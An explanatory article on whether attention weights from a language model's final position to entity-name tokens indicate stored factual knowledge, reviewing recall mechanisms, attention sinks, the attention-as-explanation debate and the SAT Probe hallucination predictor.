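# Attention to Entity Tokens as a Sign of What a Language Model Knows

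## How does a language model recall a fact about an entity?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. Training stores a large amount of factual information in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and users can retrieve some of it by asking questions. The model also produces answers when it lacks the information, often just as fluently. Researchers call plausible but wrong answers hallucinations, and several groups have looked inside models for a signal that could identify them. One candidate is attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of a text inside the network. If a model draws little information from the words that name a person, film or place as it begins its answer, it might have little information about that entity.

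Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, gave the Llama-2 family of models the prompt "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", then repeated it with the names of other players, more than 13,000 in all. The models gave the right year more often for more popular players, as measured by the number of site links on the player's page in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the less popular names. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Llama-3 8B on many kinds of fact and grouped the entities by how many readers their Wikipedia pages drew. The model was right on 52% of prompts in the most-read group and 5% in the least-read.

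The prompt about Bryant and the prompt about a little-known reserve player differ only in the name. The model gives a reliable year for Bryant and something close to a guess for the reserve player, so whatever causes that difference must enter the computation at the name.

### From prompt to prediction

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Names usually take several tokens. For example, "Mandelbrot" is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) counted a median of three tokens per name in a standard collection of news text (*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*). The tokens that name the person, place, work or organisation are the entity tokens, which some papers call subject tokens or constraint tokens. The last token of the prompt occupies the final position, where the model computes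 the first token of its answer.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The running vector $x_i^{\ell}$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

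The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this at each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions, so an MLP at the token "Bryant" has no access to the vector at "Kobe".

Attention consists of many heads per layer, each with its own small matrices. From the vector at position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and from the vector at every position $j$ a key $k_j = x_j W_K$. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is the softmax of the query-key products:

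$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's queries and keys. The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because these models never read ahead. The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V)\,W_O$$

The attention contribution from $j$ to $i$ is one term of that sum, the weight times the transformed content of position $j$. Adding the outputs of all the layer's heads gives $a_i$.

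An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so a low weight on an entity's name can reflect either a poor match with the name or a good match with another token. Suppose a head at the final position reads three tokens, and the scaled products are 2 for the last token of the name and 0 for each of the others. The name's weight is $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or about 0.79. If the name's product drops to −2, its weight falls to 0.06. But if the name's product stays at 2 and another token's product rises to 2, the name's weight still falls, to 0.47.

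### The three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the standard account of how a fact gets from the parameters to the answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested two older open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), on about 1,200 short prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. As Cheang and colleagues restate the account, early layers add the entity's attributes to its last token, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the final position, and the upper layers produce the answer from it.

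The evidence for the loading, which Geva and colleagues call enrichment, comes from applying the model's own output step to a vector from a middle layer and seeing which tokens rank highest. For the last token of "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, these include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Geva and colleagues took the top 50 tokens at the entity's last position and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 for the average of the entity tokens' input vectors. When they set the output of the MLPs at that position to zero for ten consecutive early layers, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention output reduced it by less than 30%, so most of the attributes seem to come from the MLPs.

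An MLP works on one position at a time, and "Jordan" alone does not determine a sport, so the model must first combine the parts of the name. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines how this happens in one narrow task: recalling whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football, in the model Pythia 2.8B. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. When the team disabled attention in either layer, the recall of sports collapsed, but when they replaced all later attention outputs with their averages while the model processed the name, accuracy dropped only slightly. For names of two tokens, the first two layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The next five MLP layers transform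 that sum so that a simple linear formula can recover the sport from it, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6.

The Google DeepMind team also gave the model names alone, with no hint that sport was the topic, and could still decode the sport fairly accurately. This fits the way a language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. At "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", the model has no information yet that an owner will be needed, so the early layers can only retrieve whatever attributes they have stored for Beats Music.

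An entity's last token holds only part of the information about the entity. Morand and colleagues trained models to regenerate a full name from the vector at its last token, and the best ones did so for only about 65% of names. When one of them, Phi-2, also had the surrounding text, it reached 93%. The models regenerated names that occur often in training text more accurately than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens in the name.

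The main evidence for the transfer to the final position comes from an intervention called attention knockout. Geva and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from the final position to the entity tokens and measured the change in the answer's probability. They blocked a window of neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), since information blocked at a single layer may already have crossed at another. In the middle to upper layers, the probability fell by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. So the relation reaches the final position first and can then shape the query that later heads use to read the entity. Geva and colleagues count the relation's arrival as a separate step.

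Attention heads often transfer the answer itself to the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output at that position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. With the entity tokens blocked, this fell to 30.2%. Just before the transfer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's vector. The heads therefore select one attribute among many, and heads that do this are called attribute extraction heads. Their selection depends on the earlier enrichment of the entity's vectors. When Geva and colleagues replaced the enriched vectors with ones from early layers, extraction fell by up to 50%. Some of the knowledge is also stored in the heads. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of at least one head already link the entity to the answer.

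The upper layers therefore do less than "produce the answer" suggests. In the athlete task, the Google DeepMind team replaced everything from layer 16 upwards with a fixed linear formula derived from the weights of one extraction head and the model's output weights for the three sports. With this replacement, the model still got 98% of the athletes right. The team suspects that the later MLPs mostly strengthen an answer that is already there. With only three possible answers, though, this task is among the easiest tests of factual recall.

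Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models for players, films, songs and cities: early heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads move attributes to the final position. The roles of MLPs and attention vary more between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but locates factual associations more in the attention parts of Qwen models. Recall does not always follow a single route, and Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe it as the sum of several mechanisms. In the original study, the knockout result is the strongest evidence because it measures an effect on the answer. The attribute counts and extraction rates are less certain because they rely on reading intermediate vectors through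 the output vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation.

### Why attention to the name looks like a sign of knowledge

In the example of the two basketball players, if the model has learned Bryant's birth year, the early layers can load it, or something that leads to it, at the last token of his name. That information can reach the final position only through attention. If every head there gives the name a weight near zero, almost nothing passes directly from the name, and the year has to come from somewhere else, such as the typical birth years of basketball players. Cheang and colleagues illustrate the obscure case with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Portland". A model could choose this plausible American city without using any information about Brenda Johnston.

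A head computes the key for the name from the name's vector, which includes whatever the early layers have added. If they have added little, the key may not match the queries of the extraction heads, and the weight would then be low because the information is missing. Ferrando and colleagues measured higher weights in such heads for entities that the model could recall facts about. On the same reasoning, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built SAT Probe, a simple classifier that uses these weights to predict whether an answer will be correct.

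None of this follows strictly from the three-step account, which Geva and colleagues established on correct answers only. Knockout experiments show that when a model recalls a fact, the connection to the name usually carries much of it. But a weak connection does not prove that the name held no useful information, and a strong connection will carry a wrong attribute as readily as a right one.

### Recognising, storing, answering

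"The model knows" can mean at least three things. The first is that the model recognises the entity, meaning that an internal signal marks the name as one the model has encountered and can recall something about. The second is that the model stores the particular fact, so that some prompt or intervention would bring it out. The third is that the model answers correctly on the prompt it is given. All three are probably true of Kobe Bryant's birth year in any large model, which is why people don't need the distinction in everyday talk.

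A model can recognise an entity and still get a fact about it wrong. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, so it could still get others wrong. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Such a model recognises Obama and draws on something it has learned about him, since his name often appears near "Chicago", the city where he made his career. We cannot tell from this error alone whether the model also stores the right city.

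A model can also store a fact and fail to give it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a plausible wrong one, counted over all such pairs for a question. The score can be the probability the model gives to the answer, or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. When asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name includes the code of a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Scoring by probability ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly, while the classifier ranked all 8 correctly. The word "Volvo" in the question might have helped the classifier, but the example still shows why one wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is absent.

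A model can also answer correctly by guessing, without having stored the fact. The Google DeepMind team started from several thousand athletes and kept those whose sport the model got right. They point out that if the model had been guessing among three sports for a thousand of them, about 333 correct guesses would have passed the filter. They therefore kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

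Studies that relate attention to knowledge measure knowledge differently. Yuksekgonul and colleagues label each prompt by whether the model answered it correctly. Ferrando and colleagues label entities, and they acknowledge that a lucky guess or a failed recall can put an entity in the wrong group. Neither label directly shows whether the model stores the particular fact, which is the sense of "know" that matters when weak attention is used as evidence of missing knowledge.

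## How is attention to an entity measured, and does it show what the model uses?

To judge whether attention to a name is weak, researchers have to reduce many attention weights to one number. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the final position has 1,024 attention weights for each token of the name, and the final position in Llama-2 70B has 5,120. Researchers combine these weights in different ways, and the same prompt can show strong attention by one method and weak attention by another.

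### Choosing the tokens, the position and the heads

In the three-step account of recall, the early layers gather an entity's attributes at the last token of its name, which is a reason to measure attention there. Popovič and Färber (2026) do this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the last token usually matters most, but not always. When Llama-2 7B processed a prompt about the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., most of the attention to the name went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.", perhaps because "Kelly Oubre" already identifies the player. Measuring only the last token would have missed nearly all of this attention, so the group takes each head's largest value over all the name's tokens.

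A third option is to add up the weights on all the tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.02 to "Kelly", 0.30 to "Oubre" and 0.01 to "Jr." Its attention to the player is 0.01 by the last token, 0.30 by the maximum and 0.33 by the sum. The sum tends to be higher for long names, because every extra token adds something. If obscure names split into more tokens than famous ones, the sum could hide a real drop in attention to them. The maximum understates attention that is spread over several tokens, so a head that gives 0.10 to each of four tokens scores lower than a head that gives 0.20 to one token and nothing to the rest.

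Most studies read the attention weights at the prompt's final position. This works only if the first token of the answer carries the fact. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ended their prompts with phrases such as "The player was born in", so that a year would probably come next. If the model has to write that phrase itself, the weights at the final position are the ones it uses to predict "The", and it may not retrieve the year until several tokens later. Popovič and Färber avoid this problem by reading the model's state just before it produces the name that completes the fact, wherever that name falls in the text.

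The choice of heads probably matters most. Averaging over all of them is simple, but only some heads move facts. For example, 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2 7B might extract attributes and give a familiar name an attention weight of 0.50, while the other 1,004 give every name 0.01. If the 20 heads give an unfamiliar name only 0.10, the average over all heads falls from about 0.020 to about 0.012. Noise in the other heads could easily hide that change. Researchers can instead select heads by their function, or keep every head separate and let a classifier learn which ones matter, as SAT Probe does.

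### Weight and contribution

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the transformed vectors that the weights multiply differ in length. In the notation used earlier, the size of the contribution from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the norm, or length, of a vector. Suppose a head at the final position gives a weight of 0.02 to a token of the name, whose transformed vector has a norm of 10. The contribution has a norm of 0.2. The same head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token of the prompt, whose transformed vector has a norm of 0.1, so this contribution has a norm of only 0.09. Judged by weight, the first token gets 45 times as much attention as the name. Judged by contribution, the name adds more than twice as much.

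Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that a head in a real model can give a token a large weight but read only a short vector from it. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that many heads in BERT give very large weights to a separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Most of this apparent attention disappeared when Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the norm (length) of the vector the head read. Across the separator tokens, weight and norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave the separator more weight tended to read a shorter vector there.

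For ordinary words in BERT, the correlation between attention weight and the norm (length) of the transformed vector was −0.06, so the weight gave almost no information about the norm. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the weights showed no such pattern. Names are often made of rare tokens, so if models like Llama behave similarly, a famous and an obscure name could get equal weights but contribute systematically different amounts. This would need to be measured, since BERT was trained on a different task.

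Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match German words with their English translations, and compared the results with alignments made by people. Contribution norms gave more accurate alignments than attention weights did.

A norm is also limited because it measures the size of what a head adds but not its content. A vector that pushes the answer towards "Chicago" can be as long as one that pushes it towards "Honolulu". Contributions from different heads can also cancel. If two heads add vectors of norm 1 in opposite directions, their norms add up to 2, but the combined vector is zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the norm both for each head separately and for the sum of the heads' vectors in each layer, and the two measures can rank the same prompts differently.

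### Why heads read the first token

In most language models, the first token receives the most attention, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term attention sink for this pattern and measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token in 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The share was high in every layer except the bottom two, and it often exceeded half. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

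The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is useful to the head. The first token is a convenient place because it can't attend to any other token, so its vector contains nothing from the rest of the prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The weight depends on the product of query and key, which stays high despite the small key because the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Since the values are small, the head can put most of its weight on the first token and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

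Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model needs an attention sink to solve one kind of task. Each sequence contains one marked token, where the model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first. At every other position it has to output zero. A head can't produce the zeros by shrinking the transformed vectors of ordinary tokens to almost nothing, because it needs those vectors to compute the average. At unmarked positions it has to put its attention on the first token instead. As the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the first token approaches one at all unmarked positions. The result for several layers is weaker, requiring only that at least one layer have a sink at some position. A model can solve the task without any sink if the softmax is replaced with a function that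 allows all weights to be zero.

The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo describes one in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose. The argument also extends, with few changes, to heads that must retrieve a particular earlier token, which is roughly what an attribute extraction head does. Ran-Milo leaves a full treatment of such tasks to later work.

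For measuring attention to names, it helps to think of the sink as a gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as approximately zero and rescales the other weights so that they sum to one. The weight on a name's token then splits into two factors:

$$A_{ij} = (1 - A_{i,\text{sink}})\;\tilde{A}_{ij}$$

The first factor is how far the gate is open, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the name's share of the head's attention outside the sink. Suppose two heads both give a name a weight of 0.05. One has 0.94 on the sink, so its gate is nearly closed, but the name gets 83% of the remaining weight. The other has only 0.10 on the sink, and the name gets less than 6% of the rest because most of it goes to other parts of the prompt. If the transformed vectors are the same, the name contributes equally through both heads.

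A low weight on a name can therefore also mean that the head is inactive because the prompt does not call for its function. A head that looks up the founders of companies, if one exists, would attend mostly to the sink during a question about a basketball player, however much information about him the model had stored. A single low weight is hard to interpret, but comparing the same head across prompts that differ only in the name removes much of the ambiguity. The basketball prompts of Yuksekgonul and colleagues have this form.

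Two findings suggest that the sink may not be just a harmless outlet. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews research on the sink as it relates to models that process images, mentions an analysis arguing that the sink holds structured, global information and affects the output. If so, approximating its value as zero is too simple for some models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many heads specialising in the sink are largely redundant, yet removing the start-of-text token can badly damage a model trained with it. Pruning a few of these heads may therefore do little harm even though the model needs the sink.

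### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over what attention weights reveal began well before anyone applied them to factual errors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of highlighting the words with the largest weights and presenting them as the reason for a model's output. Their main models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks process a text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer then combines the words into one vector. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying news and answering questions about a text.

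Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word and with how much it changes when the word is deleted. In the recurrent models, the average rank correlation between the weights and the first measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. They also tested whether different weights would lead to a different output. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mainly on the word "waste", but they found another set of weights that favoured different words, including "was", and produced the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

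One result in the same paper suggests a reason. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word on its own, the correlations with the first measure rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" contains information from the surrounding words, so attending to it may also bring in information from "waste". Transformers mix information between positions too, and tokens after a name may have picked up information about the entity before the final position attends to them. An attention weight therefore applies to a position in the text, and only loosely to the word there.

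Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed a trained model's attention weights separately for each text, without changing the parameters that compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this doesn't produce a model that would attend in the alternative way. They also thought the test was too strict, because several sets of weights may lead to the same prediction, and the set the model used can still be an explanation without being the only possible one.

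They then tested whether the models needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect) on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights on such a task cannot prove much. For the tasks where attention did help, they trained entire models to make similar predictions with different weights, and found that these weights could not differ as much from the ordinary ones as in the original experiment. Finally, they gave the ordinary and alternative weights to a simple model that looks at each word separately, with equal weights for comparison. On film reviews, the ordinary weights scored 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700. This suggests that the ordinary weights had captured which words matter. On a set of medical records about anaemia, however, the alternative weights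 did just as well as the ordinary ones.

The exchange did not settle the question for other kinds of model, and Wiegreffe and Pinter limited their experiments to recurrent networks with two possible outputs. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the later debate, including the view that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about attention when methods designed to measure how much each input matters already exist. One practical reason to use attention is that the model already computes the weights when it runs.

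If attention weights on entity tokens are consistently lower before wrong answers, they can help predict errors, whether or not they explain any particular answer. Concluding from a low weight that the model lacks a fact requires further assumptions, which have to be tested with an intervention. The heads must be ones that would have attended to the name if the model had the fact, and the information they took from it must have been able to affect the answer.

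### Comparing weights with causal effects

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention to names with the effect of removing the heads that attend to them. Its model, Laya, has 421 million parameters and, unlike the models in most studies of factual recall, reads its input in both directions and generates no text. Given a text, a question and several options, each with a name and a description, Laya scores each option at a special marker token. The names are labels such as "billing" or "technical", not people or places, so the experiment tests whether attention to a name shows that the model uses it, but does not involve recalling facts about entities.

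To test whether the model relied on the names, Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description. In a sample of 320 such questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9% of the time. This fell to 16.2% when they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, so the model was clearly using these connections. Accuracy on the unaltered questions hardly changed, at 90.0% compared with 90.3%.

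The attention weights did not show which heads gave the misplaced name its advantage. For each of the 448 heads, Khan and colleagues measured the attention from the markers to the names, then replaced the head's output with its average and recorded how much the advantage shrank. These two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.01. The correlation was stronger for groups of layers. Over 13 windows of four layers, attention to the names had a correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. The windows overlap, so they amount to fewer than 13 independent observations, and Khan and colleagues call the result suggestive.

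These two correlations come from different interventions. Blocking a connection stops every head in the window from reading the name but changes nothing else they read, while replacing a head's output removes everything that head does, including what it reads from other tokens. The reading of names was also spread over many heads. Removing the most important one reduced the preference for the misplaced name by only 8.8 percentage points, and when many heads do the same thing, the effect of removing one is a poor measure of how much it contributes. The figure of 0.01 is therefore good evidence against picking out important heads by their weights, but weaker evidence against using the weights of many heads together.

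High attention weights in Laya could also have little effect. In the middle layers, the markers gave on average 27.4% of their attention to the question, more than the names received even in the layers where they received the most. Yet blocking attention to the question in any window of four layers changed the preference for the misplaced name by at most 2.8 points. The markers also attended increasingly to the text they were meant to classify, but blocking that connection in all 28 layers left accuracy on the unaltered questions at 90.3%. The information may reach the markers through other tokens, or through two further layers that mix all the tokens after the main network.

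Popovič and Färber used four instruction-tuned text generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are closer to the models in the studies of factual recall. The models had to fill blanks in a sentence. Just before the second entity appeared, a linear classifier used the attention contributions to try to identify the relation between the two entities, such as "mother" or "crosses". With five possible relations, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when it had the whole output of each head, and about 65% of the time when it had only the part that came from the last token of the first entity. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

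This gap doesn't show that the models ignored the entity, because much of the information about a relation comes from other words in the sentence. Popovič and Färber suggest another reason for the gap, which matters for any measure of attention to a name. One sentence introduced a figure from Norse mythology as Jörmungandr and gave "World Serpent" as another name. The dataset marked "World Serpent" as the entity, but the information behind the classifier's decision came mostly from "Jörmungandr", and apparently not from the last token of that name. A researcher measuring attention to the marked words would have found little and might have concluded that the model wasn't using the entity. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and the method traces the classifier's decision rather than the model's own.

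Attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The paper describes attention weights as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use." However, these figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a large difference in a few heads.

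None of these tests directly checks how a large text generator recalls facts about people. The knockout experiments of Geva and colleagues come closer to doing so. Cheang and colleagues later used such interventions to separate wrong answers that depend on the entity from those that don't.

### Models with partial attention or none

All the measures so far assume that the final position can read the name in every layer. In many models it no longer can, because some layers use a local window, in which a token can attend only to others nearby. In Laya, 18 of the 28 layers are local and reach 64 tokens to each side. This made little difference to the results of Khan and colleagues, whose inputs averaged 101 tokens, and names received about as much attention in the local layers as in the others. But if a user mentions a person at the start of a long document and asks about them at the end, the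 weight on that mention is exactly zero in every local layer, whatever the model knows. Tokens in between may still pass the information along, but an average over all layers would mostly reflect the distance between the name and the question.

Changes to the attention mechanism affect these measures more in some models than in others. In Llama-2 70B, groups of heads share keys and values, but each head still has its own weights, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that their measures apply unchanged. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* describes a proposal to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax. All of a head's weights could then approach zero together, so a low weight on the name would no longer imply a high weight on something else. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, so a head can give a name a large weight and still pass on almost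 nothing. A measure of the name's contribution is meaningful only if it includes that factor.

Ran-Milo notes that sinks are absent from models with gated attention and from models based on Mamba, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. Mamba layers have no softmax weights to read. Linear attention also replaces the softmax, which lets the model keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Researchers can sometimes compute something like a weight for such layers, but it need not lie between 0 and 1 or sum to 1, so a threshold chosen for Llama-2 would not be meaningful for these layers. Hybrid models combine these layers with a smaller number of ordinary attention layers. In those models, a weight near zero on a name does not show whether the information had already reached the final position through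 the other layers.

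## Does attention to the entity predict whether the answer is right?

The idea that weak attention to a name could warn of a wrong answer comes from *Attention Satisfies*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared Llama-2's attention on questions it answered correctly with its attention on questions it got wrong. They note that more attention to a name might instead have gone together with more hallucination.

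### Questions as sets of constraints

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a factual question as a set of constraints that the answer has to satisfy, written as $(C_1, V_1), \dots, (C_K, V_K)$. Here $C_k$ is the sequence of tokens that names the constraining entity, and $V_k$ is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is a factual error if any verifier returns 0. The question about Kobe Bryant's birth year has one constraint, with the tokens of his name as $C_1$ and a check against the recorded year as $V_1$. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, one on the author and one on the date. If the model names a Hemingway book from 1952, the separate verifiers show that only the date is wrong, which a single label of "wrong" would not show.

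The group built ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. Seven have one constraint. Four of these use facts from Wikidata and cover the birth years of basketball players, the founding years of football teams, the directors of movies and the performers of songs. The other three come from CounterFact, an existing collection of factual prompts, and cover people's mother tongues, people's citizenships and the headquarters of organisations. The last three of the ten datasets have two constraints each and cover books by author and period, Nobel laureates by city of birth, and English words by first and last letter. Basketball, football and movies make up more than three quarters of the prompts.

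For questions with one constraint, an answer counted as correct only if it began with exactly the expected tokens. For books and laureates, the researchers looked up the model's answer in Wikidata and had GPT-3.5 check whether the required author, year or city was among the listed values. They kept only basketball players with at least five site links, because people with fewer often turned out not to be professional players. This also removed the most obscure players, whom the model should be least likely to know about.

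A model can also fail because the question is hard. On the word questions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues counted the English words that fit each pair of letters, and the models did worse when fewer words fit. Such failures have little to do with what the model has stored about an entity.

### Attention, accuracy and popularity

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured attention to a player by taking the norm of the name's contribution to the final position in each layer and adding the norms over all layers. When they grouped prompts by this total, the groups with more attention had higher accuracy. They also plotted attention layer by layer for the 25 answers in which the model was most confident and the 25 in which it was least confident. The name's contributions were strong in the first set, where the model was accurate, and weak in the second, where it failed. The plot omits answers of intermediate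 confidence, where a warning would be most useful.

The pattern also held between models of different sizes. When a larger and a smaller Llama-2 model both gave a player's name relatively strong attention, both usually answered correctly, and when both gave it weak attention, both usually failed. For some players, only the larger model gave the name strong attention, and it was usually the only one to answer correctly. The researchers divided each model's attention totals by the largest total in the dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger model gives names more attention in absolute terms.

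Attention also reflected how well known a player was. The group trained a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero, to estimate a player's number of Wikidata site links from attention weights alone. On players held out of training, the estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 with the real numbers in all three models. This test covered only the 4,022 players with at least 15 site links, fewer than a third of the dataset, because the group found less meaningful signal below that level. The result therefore applies only to differences between fairly well-known players, such as Kevin Willis, and very famous ones, such as Michael Jordan.

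### How SAT Probe works

SAT Probe turns the correlation into a prediction for each question. It takes the attention weight that every head in every layer gives to the entity tokens from the final position, and combines these weights in a logistic regression:

$$\hat{P}\big(V_k(\hat{Y}) = 1\big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell, h} w^{\ell,h} A^{\ell,h}_{C_k,T} + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

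The left side is the estimated probability that the model's answer $\hat{Y}$ satisfies constraint $k$. $A^{\ell,h}_{C_k,T}$ is the largest attention weight from the final position $T$ to any of the entity's tokens, for head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Training sets one coefficient $w^{\ell,h}$ for each head and the constant $b$.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset and model. They ran the model on all the prompts, used the verifier to label each answer, fitted the probe's coefficients on some of the prompts and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with ten random splits and averaged the results. Before training, they rescaled each head's weights to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This measures each weight relative to the head's usual level, so 0.02 can count as high in a head that usually puts almost no attention on names. An L1 penalty,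 which grows with the absolute size of the coefficients, pushes many of them to exactly zero.

The group compared the probe with the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gave its answer. For the four Wikidata datasets with one constraint, they also used the entity's popularity as a predictor. A combined predictor used both the attention weights and the confidence as inputs to the regression.

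### How well the probe predicts errors

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The table gives the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues for questions with one constraint. In each cell, the first number is for Llama-2 7B and the second for 70B.

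| Fact asked for | Correct answers | SAT Probe | Confidence | Popularity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 18% / 66% | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.91 |
| Team's founding year | 13% / 38% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| Movie's director | 58% / 86% | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 22% / 44% | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.85 |
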